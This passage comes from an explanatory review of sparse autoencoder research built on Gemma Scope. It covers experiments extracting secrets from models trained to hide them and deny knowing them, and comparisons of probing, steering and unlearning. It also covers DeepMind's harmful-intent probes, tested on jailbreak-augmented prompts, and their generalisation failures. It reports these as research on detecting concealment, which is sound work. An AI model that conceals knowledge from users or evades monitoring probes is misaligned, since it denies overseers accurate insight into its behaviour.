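| Token forcing after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
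| SAE, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| SAE, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

The SAE worked, but it never beat the logit lens. Another language model, Gemma 3 12B, did much better than either just by reading the hints. Cywiński and colleagues reasonably give that result little weight, because a model hiding a harmful goal would be unlikely to give clues about it. They also suggest that the logit lens had an advantage because every secret was a single token, and that SAEs might do better on more complicated secrets.

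They tested that five months later in a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which kept the Taboo game and added two kinds of secret. One version of Gemma 2 9B behaved as though it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. A version of Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions written in Base64, a simple encoding, and refused to reveal them. The team chose models that already had public SAEs. The two main advisers were Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Arthur Conmy, whom McDougall and colleagues also list under Google.

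In the new test, a smaller language model acted as an auditor. It read one exchange with the secret-keeping model, along with the output of one extraction method, and guessed the secret. For the SAE method, the researchers wanted strongly active latents that weren't active on nearly everything, so they multiplied each latent's average activation by the natural logarithm of one over the fraction of tokens on which it is usually active. A latent with an average activation of 10 that is active on one token in 1,000 scores 10 × ln 1,000, or about 69. One with an average activation of 20 that is active on half of all tokens scores 20 × ln 2, or about 14.

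With ordinary questions, information from SAEs and the logit lens helped the auditor in most settings. The same information from the original models generally didn't help, so the useful information came from the secret training. The exception was the Llama model, which could already decode some Base64. Lists of tokens helped more than written descriptions of SAE latents; the descriptions were broader and varied in quality.

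The text-only methods did much better than the others when the researchers asked the model directly for its secret. Starting the model's answer for it, or having it write the user's next message instead of its own, led the auditor to the secret over 90% of the time for both gender and the encoded instructions. SAEs and the logit lens were less effective, but still better than giving the auditor the exchange alone. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on its secret, which leaves little to find in its activations. All the methods did poorly on the Taboo models in this test, although starting the model's answer worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

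The follow-up also casts doubt on the earlier Taboo results. For a previous draft, the team trained the Taboo and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations, which left traces of the secret in the models' activations and made the methods that read activations "unrealistically effective" on Taboo. For the final version, they used ten times as many unrelated examples as secret-related ones. The 20 models in the first paper were trained only on Taboo conversations, so the SAE and logit lens figures in the table are probably too high as well.

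Nobody could train a probe for an unknown word without first listing the possible words. But in the gender test, the researchers told the auditor that the secret was the user's gender, so a probe trained to tell male from female users would have been a fair baseline. They didn't include one. In both papers, the logit lens gave the auditor similar help without an SAE.

Gemma Scope also saved much less money here than in the study of names. The first paper needed one fairly narrow SAE at one layer, which would have cost less than $600 to train at the same rates. The suite mainly spared the students the work of training the SAE and checking its quality.

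### Training without an unwanted concept

Fine-tuning can teach a model more than its developers intend. One example is emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Fixing the training data isn't always a realistic remedy. Google DeepMind gives the example of a highly capable model that detects hints that it is being trained.

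Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to train a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and to stop it from learning the cue without changing the data. Several methods failed, including one that removed unwanted directions from the gradients, the signals that determine how training adjusts the weights. They settled on removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations instead.

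In the earlier example with "red" and "triangle", removing the red direction, (1, 0), turns the activation (3, 4) into (0, 4). The later layers still receive the information that there is a triangle but not that it is red, so training doesn't push them to rely on redness.

The result depends on using the right direction. Suppose a researcher wants to remove only red triangles and uses the composite latent's direction, (0.6, 0.8). The activation for plain red, (3, 0), has a component of 1.8 along that direction, and removing that component leaves (1.92, −1.44). The model has lost some information about redness and gained a negative amount of "triangle". An SAE whose latents don't match the model's own features could therefore cause side effects when used to remove features.

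In its short history of the project, Google DeepMind gives no figures and doesn't say whether the directions came from Gemma Scope, so it's unclear how much the suite contributed. The method doesn't require an SAE. If researchers can name the concept they want to exclude, they can find its direction from labelled examples, as they would for steering. An SAE would be more useful if they didn't know what the model would learn, because they could look through the latents the training data activated and choose which to remove.

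## Tests of sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

When researchers can name the concept they care about, they can use supervised methods instead of SAEs, training them on labelled examples of the concept. The studies of names and secrets left out most of these methods. Other groups have since compared them with SAEs for detecting concepts, steering models and removing knowledge, often using Gemma Scope.

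The main attraction of SAEs is that researchers don't have to choose the concepts beforehand. These comparisons fix the concept in advance, so they don't measure an SAE's ability to find concepts that nobody had thought of.

An SAE also can't give a probe any information that isn't already in the activation, because it computes its latents from that activation. The latents could still help by presenting the information in a more convenient form. Suppose a researcher has ten labelled sentences and wants to detect mentions of basketball. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has to set 3,584 weights from ten examples, and many settings will fit those examples perfectly but fail on new ones. If one latent already represents basketball, the researcher only has to find it.

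### Probing 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Rajamanoharan and Nanda, tested whether SAEs give probes this kind of advantage. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They used Gemma Scope's SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

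For each task, the researchers took the model's activation at the last token of the text. To build an SAE probe, they ranked the latents by how much their average activation differed between "yes" and "no" examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a linear probe on those. Their five baselines used the model's activation directly, and included an ordinary linear probe (logistic regression) and a small neural network.

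With so many datasets, some SAE probe was bound to beat the baselines by luck. The researchers therefore chose whichever method scored best on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training) and measured its performance on fresh test data. They did this first with only the baselines to choose from, then with SAE probes added. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test.

Adding another method to choose from can make the result worse. Suppose a linear probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. Someone who chooses by validation AUROC would pick the SAE probe and get a test AUROC 0.02 lower than with the linear probe.

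Something like this happened with plentiful, balanced data. The SAE probes won the validation round on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. That was no surprise, because a probe with enough examples doesn't need help from the latents. The researchers had expected SAEs to do better in four harder conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result |
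|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | "Yes" examples as 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Noisy labels | Wrong labels on 0% to 50% of the training examples | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | Translated, altered or harder test examples for eight tasks | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

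In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe.

One of the shifted tasks was to tell whether a text contains the phrase "living room". One latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, they found that the latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one, so its label, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad. They also dropped latents whose labels looked irrelevant to the task, but this recovered only a small part of the loss. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had also underperformed at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts.

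The researchers used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there, which may have slightly favoured the baselines. If a concept is unclear at that layer, an ordinary probe can combine many weak signals, whereas a probe on 16 latents depends on a few of them fitting the concept well. The researchers also say that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. The results are therefore a strong reason not to use these SAEs for probing, but weaker evidence that the latents don't match the model's features.

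### Gains that disappeared

Some results looked promising at first. In October 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary probes on one dataset. Their SAE probes used each latent's highest activation across the whole text instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

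However, their baseline still used only the last token. Anthropic's baseline did use the whole text, but it took the highest value of each number in the activation. This works poorly because a single number in an activation usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline, an attention-pooled probe:

score = Σ wₜ (xₜ · v), where wₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σ exp(xₛ · q)

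Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and both sums run over all the tokens in the text. The probe learns a direction v that measures the property at each token and a direction q that determines how much each token counts. Adding this probe to the comparison lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7%. The paper gives the number of datasets as 60, but the three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the rise and fall both depend on a handful of datasets.

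SAEs also seemed good at exposing faults in datasets. In a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent was active on many ungrammatical sentences that had been labelled grammatical. The combined vote of three language models differed from the label on 25% of the 1,000 sentences checked. In another dataset, a latent for punctuation separated AI-written text from human text, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. In both cases, the researchers made the same discovery with logistic regression once they looked for it.

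The SAE still did better on the mislabelled sentences, where its single latent agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often than logistic regression did, perhaps because a classifier built on one latent can't easily learn the mistakes in its training data. SAEs were also more convenient, since Neuronpedia already had tools for inspecting and labelling latents.

Gallifant and colleagues, however, found that SAE classifiers beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues object that those probes used only one token. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that both studies looked at ways of combining tokens, so differences in how they did this can't alone explain the disagreement. To settle it, someone would have to run both methods with the same model, data and way of choosing latents.

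Newer SAE designs didn't help much either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEs from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. The newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two each in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

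The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 short texts, half of them containing the concept. A language model wrote the positive examples for less than $0.00006 per text, or under a cent per concept. The detection test included deliberately difficult negative examples, which used a related word in a different sense.

For steering, the researchers gave each model ten ordinary instructions per concept and tried 14 steering strengths. They used five instructions to choose the strength and the other five for the test. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction, and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero.

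| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

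ReFT-r1 uses the labelled texts to train one direction jointly for detection and steering. The difference of means is the simple method, described earlier, for finding a steering direction.

Most of the SAE's deficit in detection came from the labels. When the researchers ignored the labels and chose whichever latent best separated the 144 texts, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Gemma Scope often had a suitable latent, but Neuronpedia had labelled it as something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. Still, 0.917 is hardly better than the score from counting words, a method that doesn't use Gemma.

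Being better at detection did not make a method better at steering. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than the SAE. Difference of means beat the SAE on 58.7% of concepts, counting a tie as half a win. A well-written prompt beat all these methods by a much larger margin.

### Choosing latents that steer

A few months later, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench had used the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to words in the input, while others mainly affect which words the model outputs. They found that the first kind were mostly in early layers of Gemma 2, the second kind were mostly in late layers, and few latents did both strongly.

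For example, a latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary". Raising its activation slightly had no effect, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 promoted words for hair, but its strongest activations were rarely on those words. Raising its activation produced a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair.

To find latents of the second kind, the researchers gave each latent an output score, which requires no labelled examples. They used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that the latent's direction should promote. They then strongly increased the latent's activation while the model processed a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and checked whether any of those tokens became likely. The score is close to 1 if one did and close to 0 if none did.

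They reran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents above a chosen output score:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Only part of this improvement, which Arad and colleagues describe as two- to threefold, came from the filter. The scores had already risen in the unfiltered rerun, which used a different judge model and different instructions. At layer 31, that rise accounts for about three-quarters of the total gain. The other methods' scores come from the original paper, so they don't include any gain from the new judge.

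The filter also removes concepts, because AxBench pairs each latent with one concept. The SAE's average therefore leaves out the concepts whose latents were discarded, while the rival methods' averages still cover all 500. For someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept, a low output score for its latent only indicates that the SAE probably won't work.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with human ones. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and looked for Gemma Scope latents whose activity predicted users' tags for the posts, such as "baseball". They filtered by output score and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. In several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Skipping the output score filter made only a modest difference. When they tested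 100 random latents with Neuronpedia labels, the scores were close to AxBench's original ones, so their evaluation wasn't simply more generous.

This is the most favourable steering result for Gemma Scope so far, but the SAE and LoRA were tested on different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the tags for which the SAE had a good latent, while LoRA's scores are for AxBench's concepts. The tags were probably easier too, since prompting also did better on them. The comparison with prompting is fairer because both methods used the same tags. The SAE scored nearly as high as prompting on whether the concept appeared, so most of its deficit must have been in fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful for research than in products.

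Their method also needs labelled data, which gives up part of the SAE's original appeal. The same is true of an approach in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026). The paper found that choosing latents only by how well their activity tracks a behaviour does not give the best steering. Latents that point in a similar direction to a trained probe steered about equally well, which suggests using several of them together. Feature splitting would explain this, because if a concept has split into several latents, the top-ranked one covers only part of it.

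### Making a model change language

In *CLaS-Bench*, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could make a model answer in a chosen language. They asked 70 questions in each of 32 languages and steered towards each language in turn. The score is again a harmonic mean, here of the share of answers in the right language and a rating of their relevance. They used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from another group, not from Gemma Scope.

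A plain difference of means scored 84.5 out of 100 on average. The SAE version averaged 42.3, below the two prompting baselines, which scored about 67 and 68. The SAE version's scores ranged from 85.4 for Chinese to 6.1 for Tibetan. For Japanese it scored 10.0, while the plain version scored 84.6.

The two methods are more alike than these scores suggest. In the plain version, the researchers averaged the activations on text in the target language, subtracted the average for the source language, and added the result to the model's activations. In the SAE version, they did the same with the SAE's latents and used the decoder to turn the result back into an activation. They also kept the reconstruction error, so the edit didn't damage the rest of the activation.

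An activation is the SAE's reconstruction plus the reconstruction error, x = Df + c + e. Taking averages for the two languages and subtracting gives

Δx = DΔf + Δe

where Δ stands for the target average minus the source average. The plain method steers along Δx and the SAE version along DΔf. Their directions therefore differ only by Δe, the difference between the average reconstruction errors in the two languages. If the SAE had seen little Japanese in training, Δe could be large for Japanese, and the SAE version would lose part of the direction it needs. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest reconstruction error and thin language coverage as possible causes of the gap.

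But the experiment can't separate these causes from differences in how the researchers applied the two methods. They could try the plain method at every layer, but the SAE version only at the five layers that had SAEs. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the published scores compare the plain method at layer 20 with the SAE version at layer 25.

The strengths aren't comparable either, because the researchers scaled Δf to length 1 before decoding it, and decoding can change the length. Suppose two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Raising both by 0.71, a change of length 1, moves the activation by (1.13, 0.57), a distance of 1.26. Raising the first and lowering the second by 0.71 is also a change of length 1, but it moves the activation half as far, by (0.28, −0.57), a distance of 0.63. Trying a few strengths corrects for this only roughly, especially across 32 languages.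 A fair test would use the same layer and the same distance for both methods, so that any remaining gap would be due to Δe.

Other evidence suggests that SAEs can do better at this task. Gurgurov and colleagues cite a study in which Chou and colleagues switched the output language with up to 90% success by changing a single latent.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

One of the earliest comparisons using Gemma Scope was about unlearning, which means making a model lose knowledge that could help someone cause harm. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left about 13.5%.

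They worked mainly with the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3. They looked for latents that were often active on texts about dangerous biology but rarely on Wikipedia articles. Whenever one of these latents became active, they set it to a large negative number. In an earlier test on the older Gemma 2B, setting one latent to zero had made no noticeable difference.

The baseline, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on dangerous texts and preserve them on ordinary ones. RMU and the SAE method could remove similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects, such as geography and American history, but less to its predictions on ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the method of intervening on them would have to improve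 a great deal. The SAE method also leaves the knowledge in the model's weights, so it could protect only a model that users can't download.

They also tested whether the latents' own directions mattered, or whether any large push at the right moment would confuse the model. In Gemma 2 2B, pushing along the directions of random latents instead made unlearning much less effective. In the older Gemma 2B, it worked just as well, which suggests that the SAE was mainly useful there for detecting when to intervene.

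### Where SAEs did better

In the best-known case favouring SAEs, a company wanted a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program unusual inputs to find bugs. The company didn't want the tests to use regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. In *Sieve*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) used Gemma Scope SAEs, and their own SAEs for Llama models, to detect when the model was about to use a regular expression and steer it away.

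Marks, the Anthropic researcher who advised the work on secrets, wrote that if the result held up, it was the first known use of SAEs on a problem that arose in practice. The company had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the SAEs did better than supervised probes trained on examples they had collected. Kantamneni and colleagues note that labelled data were scarce here, a condition in which latents would be expected to help. But this is a single, narrow behaviour, and a program could easily recognise a regular expression in the output, go back a few lines and have the model try again.

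The 2024 workshop paper *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* compared several SAE designs with directions learned from labels. It used an even narrower task, which is to work out who receives something in a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The paper treats the supervised directions as the best an SAE could achieve, so an SAE succeeds if it matches them.

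Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has reported a more practical success with SAE probes that detect personal information for the Japanese technology company Rakuten. It trained the probes on synthetic data and tested them on real data, and they beat the other methods it tried. Goodfire argues that earlier evaluations underestimated SAEs because they used clean labels and test data much like the training data. This criticism applies only partly to Kantamneni and colleagues. They tested the effect of wrong labels on all their datasets, but used test data that differed from the training data for only eight, and none of those eight tests went from synthetic to real text.

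## DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment and its decision to deprioritise

On 26 March 2025, just under eight months after releasing Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, a post of informal research notes. In it, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described an experiment in which SAEs performed worse than linear probes, and announced that their team was putting aside most of its fundamental SAE research.

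The team had found SAEs hard to judge because nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare the latents with. The latents clearly had more structure than chance would produce. But anyone who typed an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia would see latents activate for no clear reason, and the researchers doubted that a model even has a set of "true concepts".

The team instead decided to test whether SAEs were useful. An approximate picture of a model might be enough to debug a strange failure or detect deception. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with goals like these, they should already make something new possible. The test had to be a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability, and it needed a well-made baseline. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) later argued for judging interpretability research in general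 by tasks of this kind.

### Why a few latents might generalise better

The task was to detect whether a prompt's writer intended harm. The team chose this task because its results are easy to measure, other people care about the problem, and SAEs seemed likely to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers didn't expect SAEs to outperform linear probes on familiar prompts, because probes, unlike SAEs, learn from labelled examples.

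A probe can learn three kinds of pattern from its training data. Noise appears only in the particular training examples, and a probe trained on enough data does not learn it. Spurious correlations hold for all data of the same kind but not elsewhere, while true signal holds everywhere.

Suppose an SAE has one latent for danger and one for question marks. In the training data, every harmful prompt activates the danger latent at 3 and has no question mark, while every harmless prompt has a question mark and activates only the question-mark latent, at 4. A probe could separate the two groups perfectly by subtracting the question-mark latent from the danger latent, which gives 3 for harmful prompts and −4 for harmless ones. But a harmful prompt with a question mark would score 3 − 4 = −1, so the probe would classify it as harmless. A probe that used only the danger latent would classify it correctly.

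A linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it has many ways to pick up a spurious correlation. The team expected a probe on a few interpretable latents to have fewer. But this helps only if the probe uses the right latents. In the example, the question-mark latent differs more between the two groups than the danger latent does, so a researcher who picked the latent with the largest average difference would pick the wrong one.

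### The data and the probes

The researchers used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, where probes worked most reliably. They took harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public dataset, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts. They also turned some harmful-looking prompts into innocent ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The labels followed the user's intent, so a prompt still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked and the model complied.

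This gave 4,046 training and 1,014 validation examples. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 examples from AdvBench (another collection of harmful requests), a collection of harmless prompts that models often refuse, and DeepMind's internal chat data. It also used jailbreaks and innocent rewordings that did not appear in training.

A probe has to turn a whole prompt into one score. Taking the highest value across all tokens worked best, but reading only the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well. The team suspects that Gemma gathers information about harm at that marker. If so, that could explain why taking the highest value helped SAEs less here than in Anthropic's earlier experiment.

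Smith and colleagues also worried that Gemma Scope's chat SAEs were at a disadvantage because DeepMind had trained them on the chat model's activations for text from the base model's training data. This text was formatted as user prompts and included none of the chat model's replies. The team therefore fine-tuned the SAEs on real chat data, which gave similar results to training new ones from scratch on chat data. Resetting some latents so that they could learn chat concepts made no significant difference, nor did adding the probe's prompts to the fine-tuning data.

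### What the probes scored

| Probe | Familiar prompts | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | AUROC of 1.0 in training and validation | AUROC of about 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Much worse, even on the training set | Worse, though sometimes close after fine-tuning |
| Several latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.0018 worse than on activations | 0.048 worse than on activations |

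The probes on several latents learned the familiar prompts well but generalised worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team tried between 2 and 50 latents but gave differing accounts of how many were needed. In the summary, it wrote that fitting the training set took about 20, but in the detailed results it reported that five or more largely closed the gap. Both could be true if five latents came close and 20 came closer still.

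The last row of the table rules out one excuse for the SAEs. A linear probe on the reconstruction can draw on every active latent, so its loss can't come from being limited to a few. Since x = x̂ + e, where e is the reconstruction error, a linear probe with weights w computes

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

A probe on the reconstruction lacks the second term. This made little difference on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar ones, if the reported losses are in AUROC, the linear probe on activations scored about 0.999 and the probe on the reconstruction about 0.951. At those scores, the probe on activations ranks a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one about once in 1,000 pairs, compared with about once in 20 for the probe on the reconstruction.

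Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs discard information about harmful intent. That is the natural explanation, but the probe on the reconstruction was trained separately and may have learned a pattern that failed to generalise even though a better one was available. Fine-tuning reduced the loss only from 0.048 to 0.039, so a lack of chat data in the SAEs' training explains at most part of the loss.

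### The question-mark latent

SAEs did help with one part of the project. In an early version of the experiment, the researchers looked at the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca, and one of them seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. A probe could therefore have scored well by detecting questions rather than harm. The researchers also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before the final comparison.

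An ordinary linear probe would have given no such warning, because it would have scored well and its weights have no labels to read. The researchers weren't sure they would ever have noticed the problem using only linear probes, except by reading through the data, though elsewhere in the same post they thought they could plausibly have found it without SAEs given more time. Kantamneni and colleagues had exposed similar faults by running a linear probe over a large body of ordinary text and reading the passages it scored highest.

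Cleaning the data also helped the linear probe, which would presumably have learned the same spurious patterns otherwise. A team without SAEs might have trained its probe on the original data and got a worse result on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this "slightly stacks the deck against SAEs", though they give no figure for how much the cleaning helped. The experiment compares the two detectors after an SAE has improved the data for both, so it doesn't measure the SAE's most useful contribution.

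Using SAEs to check a dataset doesn't require an SAE for the model being monitored. Because the faults are in the data, a developer could run the prompts through Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope, fix any faults they find, and then train a probe on a larger model.

### A baseline near its ceiling

The linear probe's AUROC was about 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, so SAEs could at best have tied with it. The team had hoped to find that latents protect a probe from spurious correlations, but the experiment couldn't have shown this, because a linear probe that is nearly perfect on unfamiliar data is barely affected by such correlations.

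The experiment could still show a failure, because the researchers had decided beforehand that SAEs didn't need to perform best and that coming close in a different way would be encouraging. The probes on SAE latents fell clearly short of even that.

The team was also surprised by how well the linear probe performed, and concluded in its summary that linear probes are "really good and cheap". They need little compute because a linear probe does far less arithmetic per token than the model itself. By January 2026, Google had added probes to its deployed Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

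How well probes generalise depends a lot on their training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish Alpaca's instructions from one of two collections of harmful prompts. They tested seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The probes were right at least 98.8% of the time on new prompts from the same collections, but they detected at most 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and at most 43.4% of those in AdvBench. One probe on Gemma 3 27B detected none of the HarmBench prompts.

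Some of the difference from DeepMind's result may come from the choice of metric. Accuracy depends on the cutoff score above which the probe labels a prompt harmful, but AUROC does not. Suppose the cutoff is zero, and on a new dataset the harmful prompts all score −1 and the harmless ones −3. The probe labels every prompt harmless, but its AUROC is 1.0 because every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one. Moving the cutoff to −2 would correct the labels.

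But changing the classification threshold wouldn't fix every problem Wang and colleagues found. They rewrote harmful prompts to ask for something innocent in the same grammatical form, such as how to make bread, and their probes classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When they also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to between 83% and 100% in the cases they tested. The probes had mostly learned how harmful prompts are phrased. The question-mark latent had revealed a similar fault in DeepMind's data, which Smith and colleagues removed. They also trained on deliberately confusing examples.

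A test on messier data would have given SAEs more room to beat a linear probe. They might still have failed, as they often did when Kantamneni and colleagues changed the test data. Wang and colleagues did not include SAEs in their study.

### Four possible explanations

After the experiment, the team was much less sure that even an ideal SAE should generalise better than a linear probe. The original argument assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that each of these has its own latent or small group of latents. Smith and colleagues suggest four ways in which this could be wrong:

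| Possible explanation | What would follow |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | Even a perfect SAE would fail here, which is a serious problem if people need to detect concepts like this one |
| The concepts are simple, but the SAE learned distorted versions of them | Better training might help |
| Some of the necessary concepts are missing from the dictionary | Better training might help here too |
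| The SAE represents spurious patterns as cleanly as real ones | A person could remove the misleading latents, though the team had already removed many of the patterns from the data |

They guess that several of these are true at once. The losses on the reconstruction are consistent with a dictionary that lacks some concepts, and the improvement from chat data suggests that the original SAEs had learned some concepts poorly. The question-mark latent is a clear example of a latent that represents a spurious pattern.

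It is harder to test whether harmful intent is a simple concept for the model. It may only be a vague category that depends on the labeller's values, though the team notes that, if so, it would be surprising for a linear probe to generalise so well to prompts from other sources.

### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening but said they weren't enough on their own to change the team's direction. They also cited the negative results on probing, unlearning and steering from Kantamneni, Farrell, Wu and their colleagues, and a study by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. They knew of a few successes, including the work on regular expressions by Karvonen and colleagues, but considered most of them niche or contrived. They thought that no single failure proved much, but that good uses for SAEs shouldn't have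 been so hard to find if SAEs were a big step forward.

These studies were less independent of DeepMind than the team's phrase "parallel external work" suggests. Rajamanoharan and Nanda helped write the probing study, and Arthur Conmy, another author of the DeepMind post, helped write the unlearning study. Much of the evidence therefore reflects one group's choice of tasks. This is no reason to distrust the findings, since researchers who had invested heavily in SAEs had little to gain from showing that the method failed.

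The DeepMind team said it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" but would keep SAEs as a tool, particularly for exploring unexplained failures. It planned instead to compare different versions of a model, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason before they answer. It might return to fundamental research on SAEs if it found an important and tractable question, or if others made progress on their main flaws.

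The researchers denied that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. They wanted future work to focus less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on why SAEs fail at practical tasks. They also suggested looking for cheaper ways to train SAEs, even if quality suffered somewhat. They were somewhat encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, a modified design that had reduced feature absorption.

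The DeepMind team also thought that SAEs and related methods, including transcoders, were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and plausibly never would. They speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs", though the summary at the top of their post leaves out "somewhat". Neither version is based on an estimate of how much the field had invested or should have invested.

The post also contains research the team left unfinished. One note is about latents that are active on a large share of tokens and often seem to have no clear meaning. SAEs are usually scored by averaging the interpretability of their latents, which can hide these. Suppose 990 latents each respond to a rare pair of words, on one token in 100,000, and score 0.9 for interpretability, while another ten are each active on half of all tokens and score 0.1. The plain average is 0.89. Weighting each latent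 by how often it is active gives an average of 0.10, which is much closer to what someone would see when looking at a typical sentence. The team's earlier studies, including the ones cited for Gemma Scope, had sampled latents without this weighting.

Standard training does nothing to discourage such latents, because the sparsity penalty depends only on the total activity. Two latents that are each active on 10% of tokens cost the same as one active on 19% and another on 1%. The team added a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

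penalty = λ × Σ pᵢ (1 + pᵢ / p₀)

Here pᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i is active, and p₀ sets how common a latent must be before the extra term dominates. With p₀ at 10%, the penalty is 0.40λ for the even pair and 0.56λ for the uneven pair. The change removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. But a commenter objected that those latents might represent something real, and that splitting them up could take the SAE further from the model's own features. One of the researchers replied that this was plausible, and that they would probably have checked the method further if they were continuing with SAEs.

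### Replies to the decision
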